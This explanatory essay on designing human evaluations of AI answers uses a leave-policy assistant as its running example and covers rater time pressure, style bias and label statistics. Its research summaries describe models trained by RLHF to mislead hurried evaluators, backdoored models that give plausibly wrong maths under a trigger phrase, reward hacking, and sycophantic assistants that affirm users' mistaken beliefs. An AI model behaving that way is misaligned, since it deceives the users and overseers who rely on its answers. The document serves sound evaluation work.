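An AI system can still help the officer find the right clause in a long policy, as long as the officer reads the clause and takes the number from it. The record should include the clause and whether a person or a model wrote the reference. Without this information, a ban is hard to enforce, and a colleague who later doubts the reference has nothing to check.

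### What editing saves

Editing became common for good reasons. In the early 1990s, the team building the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically annotated text, compared correcting automatic word labels with writing them from scratch. Berzak and colleagues report that correcting was much faster and produced more consistent, higher-quality labels. In their own test, though, editing gave lower quality, so the benefit to quality apparently depends on the task and the program.

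Seeing a suggestion first doesn't always save time either. Schroeder and colleagues expected GPT-4's suggestions to speed up their crowdworkers, but workers who saw them averaged 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for workers who didn't. The workers with suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the difference. For a short answer, reading and assessing a suggestion can also take longer than writing the answer unaided.

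Seeing the model's answer first makes people more consistent, but their agreement is then weak evidence that they are right. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five crowdworkers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the themes were already highlighted. If two officers edit the same 10-day answer and both overlook the manager's approval, their references will agree closely, but both will be incomplete.

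Editing makes the most sense for long texts. Amazon's translation service handles millions of segments a month, and Dhaipule and colleagues say that collecting new corrections for each model would be far too expensive, let alone new translations. A lawyer who reviews a 10-page contract can't write a new one for every test, but can spend five minutes listing the clauses it must contain before opening the draft, and then edit with the list at hand.

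Answers about leave are short, so writing the reference answer first takes the officer little extra time. For the 40 core questions that every version has to answer, the officer can prepare lists of facts before the session and reuse them until the policy changes. For questions that raters word themselves, it is enough to write a line such as "5 days, approval, end of March" before pressing Enter.

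Follow-up questions are harder to prepare for, because the officer doesn't know what to ask until the assistant has answered. For these, it is more practical to label the answer first, then hide it and write the facts from the policy. If the officer also wants to show an engineer what went wrong, they can edit the assistant's text, but the team should store the edited version as a correction and keep it out of the test set.

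## What time pressure does to the judgment

Opening the policy for every question and writing down the required facts both take time. If the personnel officer has three hours to ask 100 questions, each question gets 108 seconds. In that time the officer has to think of the question, type it, read the answer, check it, click a label and perhaps write a correction. An officer who falls behind will probably save time on the checking, because the session can't continue without a question and a label but can continue without a check.

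### Where the hurry comes from

Sometimes an employer sets the pace. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, average handling time is one of the most widely used metrics in data work.

Pay per task has a similar effect even without a time limit. Suppose a company pays $1.25 per rated answer and expects each to take five minutes, or $15 an hour. A rater who spends ten minutes looking things up earns $7.50 an hour, and one who clicks after two minutes earns $37.50.

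The officer is salaried and doesn't lose money by checking, but the chat window still creates some pressure to rate quickly. The officer may already have a follow-up question in mind and might forget it if they leave the conversation to find the right clause. Someone who judges saved answers in a spreadsheet can more easily leave a difficult row blank and come back to it.

People also speed up when nobody is hurrying them. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the tone of tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Some of that speed comes from skill. After ten questions about carry-over, the officer knows the clause by heart and doesn't need to open it again. But the officer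 may also stop opening clauses they know less well.

### Which checks go first

The easiest checks to skip are those that leave no trace in the record. An officer who relies on memory gives the same Good label as one who opened the policy. A programmer can approve code that looks sensible without running it, or test it on one easy input but not on an empty list. A rater may stop reading a long answer once the main point seems right. That rater will miss the mistake if the leave assistant gives the correct limit in its first sentence but wrongly promises a cash payment in its last.

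Skipping these checks usually produces more false Goods than false Bads. Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Of the wrong answers, 5 are obviously wrong and 15 look plausible. Of the right answers, 5 look odd, perhaps because the policy has a surprising exception. An officer who checks everything labels all 100 correctly.

Suppose the officer has time to check only 40% of the answers and judges the rest by appearance. The officer catches 6 of the 15 plausible mistakes and clears 2 of the 5 odd-looking right answers. That leaves 9 false Goods and 3 false Bads, so the Good rate is 86% when the true figure is 80%. The real imbalance may be larger, because an officer in a hurry will tend to check the answers that look odd, which removes false Bads but leaves the plausible mistakes labelled Good.

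The errors that time pressure causes depend on what the rater does when unsure. A strict rater who marks every unchecked answer Bad will mislabel many correct answers. But in an ordinary session, most answers are right and look right, so raters naturally default to Good.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on hurried raters. The experiment tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing. In RLHF, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict such ratings, and then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

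In one task, evaluators had 3 minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for it. In the other task, they had 10 minutes to decide whether a program solved a coding problem, and they could run it on their own inputs. The correct verdicts came from people who had read the passages without a time limit, and from running an average of 34 tests on each program.

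The evaluators had relevant experience. For the passages, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept 35 after a practice round. For the programs, they hired 20 students with Python experience and kept 10. The evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after the training, without knowing which version wrote them or seeing any question twice.

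The training hardly improved correctness in any of the three setups, but the evaluators approved more answers:

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved | All judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, predicted ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Passages, predicted preferences from a public chatbot comparison site | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
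| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

The middle column of percentages is the share of wrong answers labeled Good. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated it only for questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

Even before the training, the evaluators were wrong on the passages more than 40% of the time, compared with about half the time for random guessing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The evaluators used their full three minutes on average, enough time to read about a fifth of a passage.

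Ten minutes gave evaluators time for only a few tests of each program, and in a pilot they wrote an average of 2.4 simple ones. After the training, some wrong programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote. One passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, 558 seconds compared with 540, so they weren't putting in less effort.

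But everyone worked under the same limits, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors came from lack of time. An evaluator with an hour might have found most of the mistakes, or might still have accepted many of them because the arguments had become more persuasive.

### Doubts about the training result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the effect of the training. They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and prone to *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high score without doing the task well. When they corrected the problems in one of the three setups, they found no evidence for the original claims. They caution in the LessWrong version of their critique that their own evidence is not comprehensive.

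In the passage task, the model may not have seen the passage during training. Wen and colleagues' list of training data includes only the question and the answer options as the model's input. If the list is complete, the model had no good way to learn which answer was right, so it could improve its ratings mainly by arguing better. When the researchers also trained models directly on correctness, using the true answers as the reward, correctness rose and the approval of wrong answers increased much less.

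The models are also old and small by current standards. Wen and colleagues used versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so we can't assume their percentages hold for a current assistant.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives related evidence, though it doesn't repeat the earlier experiment. It measured the decisions people made after talking to an assistant in a marketplace. After RLHF, *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements) did nearly twice as much damage to those decisions. The faulty training code in the earlier experiment therefore doesn't settle whether feedback can make models more misleading. The finding that experienced people often misjudge a long passage in three minutes doesn't depend on the training.

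### What a 30-second glance can detect

In *DecepChain*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people much less time. They trained small models to solve maths problems normally but to give wrong answers with plausible working whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Fifteen people each read 150 responses and had 30 seconds to mark each one "Trust" or "Don't Trust".

Participants trusted the deliberately wrong responses almost as often as ordinary ones. They were much more suspicious of responses from an older technique, which sometimes put strange phrases such as "Luminous serendipitous conundrum" in the middle of a calculation. When judging quickly, people noticed odd wording far more easily than bad reasoning.

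The design can't measure careful checking, because the instructions told people to judge whether the reasoning looked plausible at first glance and not to verify the answers step by step. Someone who trusted a wrong but plausible solution had followed the instructions. No group was given more time to decide or allowed to do the calculation.

The comparison with ordinary responses also doesn't show how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The ordinary models solved only about 13% of the hardest set of problems, which came from a mathematics competition. Most of their responses to those problems were probably wrong too, so the participants had no reason to trust them more.

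*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how much time people had. Those with sufficient time were better at evaluating the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of information. Even with sufficient time, though, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those who had no model. The researchers advise caution because the differences between these groups were modest. Participants also weren't labelling chat answers, but the experiment provides more direct evidence that time matters than either Wen and colleagues or Shen and colleagues do.

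### Faster raters who still agreed

The Setswana study is the main evidence against blaming speed for lower agreement. Abdulmumin and colleagues had timestamps for every label on 3,565 tweets, so they could compare the students' speed with their agreement. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, from a kappa of 0.82 to 0.64, after their speed had levelled off. The students also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

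Agreement was more closely related to the time between the students' labels. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The students spread the later batches over more days, partly to work around tests and deadlines, and Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that the students' standards drifted and their attention weakened. The early batches had both high agreement and short gaps, so the longer gaps may not themselves have lowered agreement.

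The researchers also looked for "autopilot", where someone keeps clicking the same label without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is rather weak evidence of autopilot, because randomly shuffling the dataset's final labels would produce an average run of about 1.6.

This doesn't show that a timer is harmless, because these students became faster through practice and could slow down whenever they liked. A tweet is also short and contains nearly everything needed to judge its tone, so there was little to skip. The evidence needed to judge an answer about leave is in another document, which a rater short of time might not read.

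Agreement is also the wrong test for the harm described above. In the earlier example, suppose two officers check nothing and judge all 100 answers by the same appearances. Both mark the 15 plausible mistakes Good and the 5 odd-looking right answers Bad, so they agree on every answer and are wrong about 20 of them. If one officer slows down and checks everything, agreement falls to 80%, even though that officer's labels have improved.

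Kappa may not reveal this. Abdulmumin and colleagues used a version that doesn't penalise raters for favouring one label, which makes sense when most tweets really do have the same tone. But under that version, two people who clicked Good for every answer without reading would get a perfect kappa of 1.

To find out whether speed is causing mistakes, a team has to compare the quick labels with correct ones. A colleague could take 40 answers from the session, including plenty marked Good, and label them with the policy open and no time limit. If the colleague finds 6 wrong answers among those the officer approved, the officer was missing mistakes, even if the two officers agreed closely. The officer could then relabel the same 40 slowly, which would help show whether the cause was haste or a misunderstanding of the policy.

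### Working to an estimated time

Professional raters often have less control over their pace than the officer does. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a campaign group, surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). The workers' jobs included rating chatbot answers, judging search results and moderating content.

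Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of this group said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason, and 33% did so frequently every week.

One worker described having five minutes to review each video for rule violations, even when the video was three hours long. If the worker took ten minutes, the company paid for five. Another had about five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired if it went over its maximum time, and the worker earned nothing for it, even after an hour's work.

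The interviews include people who rated for Google through contractors. One described fact-checking all day with five minutes per task under close monitoring. Another recalled a manager warning raters that they would lose their jobs if they didn't work faster. There were similar complaints about work on Google's earlier chatbot, Bard. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* relayed a Bloomberg report about contractors who reviewed Bard's answers at "breakneck speeds" for as little as $14 an hour.

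A more recent account comes from Bianet, a Turkish news site. A communications expert it calls Victoria worked through a digital talent broker on a project for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and she could no longer earn anything for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled. Victoria's billed hours fell from 20 a week to three in her last two weeks combined, and she spent much of her time refreshing the page, hoping for a new task. Someone in that position has a strong reason to finish quickly and not to argue about the time allowed.

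These accounts are good evidence that some raters work under severe time pressure, but they don't show how common it is. The union and the campaign group found participants through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints, and Victoria is one anonymous worker. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google alone may rely on up to 12,000 contract AI workers, so 160 people across 28 employers are a small sample. Nobody checked these workers' labels, so the accounts can't show how many were wrong.

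Skipped tasks can also distort the results, because raters are most likely to skip answers that are long or hard to check, and those probably contain more mistakes. If the company calculates a Good rate from the remaining answers, the system will seem better than it is even if every label is correct.

### Giving raters time for the hard answers

The simplest remedy is to remove the timer, at least for answers that need checking. For the leave assistant, the officer might need 30 seconds to confirm the carry-over limit but five minutes to work out the entitlement of a part-timer who joined in March. If 70 questions take a minute each and 30 take five, the session lasts 3 hours and 40 minutes. A team that has only two hours should ask fewer questions rather than give each one less time, as long as it doesn't cut only the hard ones. Having only 50 labels makes the Good rate less certain, but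 the team can calculate that uncertainty from the number of labels, which it can't do for the mistakes a hurried officer missed.

Raters who are paid per task need an hourly rate or higher pay for hard items. Otherwise, removing the timer only lets them work longer for the same money. Either change costs the employer more, and some raters will take longer than they need.

A "Cannot tell" button gives raters an alternative to guessing. Suppose the officer marks 74 answers Good, 12 Bad and 14 "Cannot tell". If the team drops the 14, the Good rate is 74 out of 86, or 86%. This is probably too high, because the uncertain answers are likely to include more of the hard questions. Until a colleague has checked them, the team can more honestly report a rate between 74% and 88%. At five minutes each, the checks take 70 minutes.

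An "unsure" button will be of little use if raters lose money by clicking it. Wen and colleagues let evaluators say they were unsure but deliberately discouraged it. For programs, they paid $2 for "unsure", $9 for a completely confident verdict that was correct, and $1 for one that was wrong. An evaluator with no idea whether a program worked could toss a coin, claim to be certain, and earn $5 on average. The researchers wanted people to commit to a verdict, which is understandable in an experiment, but a team that wants to know which answers need a second look should pay the same for every button.

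Some raters will then use "Cannot tell" to avoid work. A reasonable safeguard is to ask them what they would need to decide, such as a clause they couldn't find or a colleague who knows about parental leave. Replying takes a few seconds, and the team learns whom to send the AI's answer to.

According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google had encouraged raters to pass specialised answers on to someone else if they lacked the necessary expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. This makes it easier to get every answer rated, but a rater who understands only the introduction to a medical answer can't know whether the dose is right. If a company wants partial ratings, it should at least record which parts the rater judged.

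Software can also log the time between the end of the answer and the click. At 250 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes 72 seconds to read, so a Good label after 10 seconds is worth rechecking, though 10 seconds may be enough for a one-sentence answer. The log can't show whether the officer was reading the policy or away from the desk, and if the team rewards long reading times, raters will learn to wait before clicking. It is therefore best to use the log to choose which answers to recheck, not to rank the raters, many of whom already work under close monitoring.

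Reading times would also help researchers. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) examined how the length of a model's answers affects people's ability to find errors in them. Longer answers also took longer to read, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from those of reading time or fatigue. They recommend that future studies limit or log the time.

For factual questions, requiring a source before the label is probably the most useful change. The officer must open the policy and enter the clause number before clicking Good or Bad. If this adds a minute per question, it adds an hour and 40 minutes to a session of 100. If that is too long, the team can require a clause only for Good labels, since a missed check most often produces a false Good. But this makes Bad the quicker button, which may tempt a tired officer. Requiring a clause for both labels on only the 40 core questions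 avoids that problem and adds 40 minutes. Someone should still look up a few of the clauses, because an officer in a hurry can type the same number every time.

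## Why fluent, confident or agreeable wrong answers are marked Good

An officer who doesn't open the policy still has to choose a label, and the only evidence on the screen is the answer itself. Suppose one version of the leave assistant says that the carry-over limit may be about 10 days but the user should check. Another says that staff can carry over up to 10 days under the leave policy, lists the steps, and adds that the days will appear in their balance in January. Both are wrong about the limit, but the officer is more likely to mark the second one Good because it is longer, sounds more certain, and reads as if someone had looked up the rule.

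A language model's style is a much poorer guide to whether it is right than a colleague's, because the model can write just as fluently about a wrong limit as about a right one. Relying on style is still understandable, since a colleague who talks confidently and in detail about carry-over has usually dealt with it before.

In the signal detection model, a confident tone has the same effect as a lower threshold. Suppose it adds 0.5 to the impression that the officer from the earlier example has of every answer, right or wrong. The officer, who marked 76 right and 6 wrong answers Good, would then mark 79 right and 10 wrong ones Good. The Good rate would rise from 82% to 89% although the assistant is no more accurate.

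The 0.5 is invented, but *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) describes the same pattern for length. Participants read explanations from language models and reported how confident they were in the answers. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording also raised their confidence. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to value dense answers with many references, even when the references were not credible or relevant.

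Wrong answers can even look better than right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong ones, about 53 seconds compared with 63. These results are not typical, because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. But a leave policy may well contain a few rules that most people would guess wrong.

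### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran the most direct test of tone in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to vary the style. One instruction was to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if the model knew the topic very well, and another was to respond cautiously, as if it didn't. Two more were to use technical language and to use words suited to a child.

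Crowdworkers then marked whether each output contained various kinds of error. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,500 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table excludes outputs in which the model refused to answer.

| Style requested | Outputs in which crowdworkers marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
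| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors in cautious outputs at more than half the researchers' rate, but in assertive outputs at less than a tenth of it. They also marked 2.6% of assertive outputs as misrepresenting the request, while the researchers marked 19.3%. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers marked.

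The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three outputs. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But neither problem can explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The models are old, so current error rates may be very different.

The instructions told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But each task paid £0.60 and covered seven kinds of error in two outputs. The study's median pay was over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes per pair, so few workers can have looked up much. They saw two outputs at once but gave each its own yes or no, so the result probably applies to Good/Bad labels better than one from a pairwise comparison would.

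In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark errors and another group score the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. The people scoring quality may not have noticed the factual errors.

### Looking for errors first

The group that checked for errors also gave an overall score at the end. For nearly every kind of error, their scores were more closely related to the errors than were the scores from people who never saw the list of errors. Asking about specific faults first therefore changes what an overall score measures. The average scores hardly changed, with the largest rise being 0.03 points for one model and the largest fall 0.13 for another.

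This experiment's outputs included the original human-written texts, which researchers often use as reference answers. After checking for errors, crowdworkers gave these references the lowest average score of the five sources, 3.50, though the lowest-scoring model was only 0.01 points ahead. Among people who hadn't seen the list, the references came third with 3.62. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 8.3% of the references, more than for any model, but nobody confirmed that these were real errors.

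The human-written references were therefore neither clearly worse than the models' outputs nor clearly better liked. The personnel officer's reference answer, "5 days, with a manager's approval, to use by the end of March", could easily get a lower score for overall quality than a friendly paragraph that gives the limit as 10 days. A team should compare the facts in the two answers rather than ask which is more appealing.

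### Answers that accept the rater's mistake

A live rater also writes the question, which can contain a mistake. Suppose the officer wrongly remembers a limit of 10 days and asks when their 10 carried-over days will appear in their balance. The reply "in January" answers exactly what the officer asked and contradicts nothing they believe. A correct answer would have to say that they can carry over only 5, and the officer may think the assistant has misunderstood.

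Assistants often go along with such assumptions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on prompts mostly about personal situations. Without special instructions, it accepted the user's framing in about 50% of its responses, according to an LLM judge. When the researchers told it to put accuracy before agreement, this fell to 20%. Chatbots also give more arguments for the side the user already favours. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an average of 62% of the considerations an ordinary chatbot raised supported the person's initial leaning.

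This tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called *sycophancy*. It is harder to establish whether people reward it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which people had picked the better answer in each pair. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

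Sharma and colleagues then took 266 misconceptions, such as that the seeds are the spiciest part of a chili pepper. For each one, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that argued convincingly for the misconception and one that explained why it was wrong. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for the more difficult misconceptions. The study's figures of 95% and 45% for preferring sycophantic answers measure the preferences of a model trained partly on human choices, not people.

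The crowdworkers weren't allowed to look anything up and weren't the people who supposedly held the mistaken belief. The researchers had picked each false answer from 4,096 attempts, so it was probably more persuasive than an ordinary assistant's answer. The experiment therefore tests whether people can recognise a good argument for something false, but it can't show how much an officer enjoys being agreed with.

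Pairwise results like these may not carry over to Good/Bad labels. If two answers seem about equally good, a slightly more agreeable tone can decide which one a person picks. If the same person labeled each answer separately, they might mark both Good. Tone changes a Good/Bad label only when the answer is close to the rater's threshold for Good.

Two studies had people rate a single assistant after a live chat. In one, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model rated its responses 9% higher in quality than others rated a model that didn't simply take their side.

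Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini:

| Version | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Trust (out of 5) | Correct at the end of a test in which a user keeps pushing a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 3.76 | 3.73 | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 4.41 | 4.26 | 59.6% |

The other two versions had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The strongly sycophantic one got only 8.7% right in the same test, yet its ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the version without instructions.

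This doesn't mean people prefer wrong answers, because the discussions were about opinions and the accuracy test was separate. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. Agreement probably helps only up to a point. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), trust and perceived competence rose as an AI validated users more, then fell when the validation became excessive.

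Raters in both live studies had no policy to look up. The studies are good evidence that agreement affects how people rate a conversation, but weaker evidence that an officer with the right clause on the screen would accept a limit of 10.

### What a preference hides

Raters can also reward a feature they don't care about. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that its better answers kept mentioning "AI", while many of its answers without the word were unhelpful or harmful. Twenty people then picked the best and worst of four answers to each of 993 prompts. In 36.05% of cases, the best answer contained the word and the worst didn't. The reverse happened in only 1.31%.

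These people were probably choosing helpful answers, as the instructions asked. When the researchers matched answers with and without the word for quality, an LLM judge more often favoured the ones without it. But the choices alone don't show this, so someone who saw only them might conclude that people like reading about AI.

Good labels have the same gap as the survey's best and worst choices. If the leave assistant begins its correct answers with a cheerful greeting, the officer's Good labels will be associated with greetings as well as with correct limits. Anyone who later trains a model on the labels will need another way to separate the two.

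### Raters who don't know the subject

A rater who lacks the relevant knowledge may be unable to check an answer, however much time they have. The personnel officer can look up the carry-over limit but may not know how the tax office treats a payment for unused leave. In that case, the officer can judge whether the assistant explains the tax rules clearly, but not whether the explanation is correct.

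In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on Google's decision, mentioned earlier, to have raters judge the parts of a specialised answer that they understood. The change affected raters working on Gemini through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic. The old guidelines had given coding and maths as examples of the "critical expertise" a rater might lack. The new ones reportedly told raters not to skip prompts that required such expertise, but to note that they didn't know the subject. Raters could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to pass the task to someone better qualified.

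Google replied that raters also judge style and format. It said their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, but taken together help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood.

This defence is reasonable for formatting, since contractors can spot a broken table without medical training. But they also assessed truthfulness, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. Uninformed ratings of truthfulness are a poor measure in aggregate, even if they never affect an algorithm. The note about missing expertise helps only if someone uses it to exclude those ratings. The news reports don't compare ratings from before and after the change, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

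Style can influence experts too. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study probably gave some weight to length, and an experienced officer can be confident about a limit that is a year out of date.

### Separating correctness from style

The team can replace the single label with two. The first records whether everything in the answer about the policy is right, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Cannot tell". The second records whether the answer is clear and pleasant to read. Only the first counts towards the Good rate. An officer who likes how a wrong answer reads can then record that without marking it correct.

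This probably helps, but the two labels won't be fully independent. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false and the instructions asked them to judge each error separately. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression and it influences their other judgments. They suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained raters, but didn't test whether these work.

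If the officer has to copy the deciding sentence from the policy instead of just entering the clause number, the evidence is on the screen with the answer. A confident tone has much less influence when "up to 5 unused days" appears beside the assistant's 10. In the signal detection model, with a d′ of 4 and a threshold of 2, adding 0.5 to every impression raises the Good rate only from 79% to 81%. For the officer who relied less on the policy, the same change raises it from 82% to 89%.

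The officer should find the sentence without the assistant's help, because an assistant can quote a real clause that doesn't apply. Evidence can also make people overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), people checked claims using retrieved passages, a model's explanations or both. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, was above 0.6 even when they were wrong.

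The officer can avoid building a mistake into the question by asking what the limit is instead of mentioning 10 days. But staff will ask questions with false assumptions, so a few such questions should stay in the test. For these, the officer writes down the correction beforehand and marks as wrong any answer that omits it.

Matching raters to subjects is mostly a scheduling task. The personnel officer could rate answers about leave and someone from payroll could rate answers about payments, with a "Not my subject" button for anything else. None of these studies compared matched raters with unmatched ones, but Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers did worse on harder misconceptions, which suggests that subject knowledge would help.

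When a team compares two versions, the software can send each question to one of them at random and hide which one answered. Otherwise an officer who has heard that the new version is better may rate it more generously. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming a human, an AI or both as the source biased people's judgments of faulty reasoning, which provides some indirect support for this concern. The officer may still recognise a version by its style, especially if only one uses bullet points.

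A small test can show whether style is affecting the labels. A colleague rewrites 20 of the answers in the same plain wording without changing any facts, and mixes them with 20 unchanged answers. A week later, the officer labels them all again without seeing the old labels. If several of the rewritten answers go from Good to Bad, the original wording may have hidden mistakes. The unchanged answers are included because the officer might also have become stricter.

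## How far the labels can be trusted

Suppose the personnel officer labels all 100 answers correctly and marks 82 of them Good. Another 100 questions of the same kind would probably still give a different number, because they might happen to include a few more or a few fewer that the assistant gets wrong. This sampling error is the easiest uncertainty in a Good rate to calculate.

### How much 100 questions can show

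The usual tool is the *Wilson interval*, a range for a percentage that comes from a limited number of yes/no results. For a Good rate g from n answers, the 95% interval is:

(g + z²/2n ± z√[g(1 − g)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 82 Good out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 73% to 88%. If many teams ran such sessions and calculated this interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the assistant's long-run Good rate. The simpler formula in many textbooks, g ± 1.96√[g(1 − g)/n], gives nearly the same result here but fails when g is near 0 or 1. For 20 Good out of 20, it gives a range from 100% to 100%, although 20 questions can't prove that the assistant is perfect, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

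Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many questions. With 328 Goods out of 400, the interval is still 78% to 85%, so small improvements are hard to detect. If a new version gets 86 Goods on 100 different questions, the interval for the 4-point gain is roughly −6 to +14 points.

When comparing two versions of an AI, it helps to ask both the same questions and look only at the labels that changed. If 10 answers went from Bad to Good and 6 went from Good to Bad, that is little evidence of progress, because 16 coin tosses would split at least that unevenly nearly half the time.

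The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. For answers from the same chat, statisticians divide n by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of answers per chat and ρ is how strongly they correlate. With ten answers per chat and a hypothetical correlation of 0.2, the 100 answers give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 67% and 91%.

### Correcting for the rater's mistakes

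The Wilson interval takes every label as correct. To allow for mistakes, let h be the share of right answers that the officer marks Good, f the share of wrong answers that the officer marks Good, and p the share of answers that are really right. The Good rate is then:

g = hp + f(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (g − f) / (h − f)

For the officer from the threshold example, h is 95% and f is 30%, so a Good rate of 82% means that 0.52/0.65, or 80%, of the answers were right. Epidemiologists use the same formula for imperfect medical tests and call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it this way.

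The formula fails when h equals f, because the rater then approves right and wrong answers equally often and the labels carry no information about p. It can also give impossible results. If the same officer marks 97 answers Good, the formula puts the assistant's accuracy at 103%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) point out in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the estimate is often negative in disease surveys. An impossible result may be due to chance, or h and f may be wrong for that session.

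Someone has to measure h and f by checking answers. Suppose a colleague checked an earlier session and found that the officer had marked 76 of the 80 right answers and 6 of the 20 wrong ones as Good. That puts f at 30%, with a Wilson interval from 15% to 52%. Using those two limits in the correction gives a p of 84% and 70% respectively.

That range still leaves out the uncertainty in h and in the new session's own Good rate. Edwards and colleagues give a variance that covers all of it. With m right and r wrong answers checked, it is:

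[g(1 − g)/n + p²h(1 − h)/m + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/r] / (h − f)²

In the example, the square root of this is 7.3 percentage points, which gives an interval from about 66% to 94%. The corrected figure of 80% is less precise than the raw 82%, but it estimates the share of answers that are actually good, while the raw figure is only the share labelled Good.

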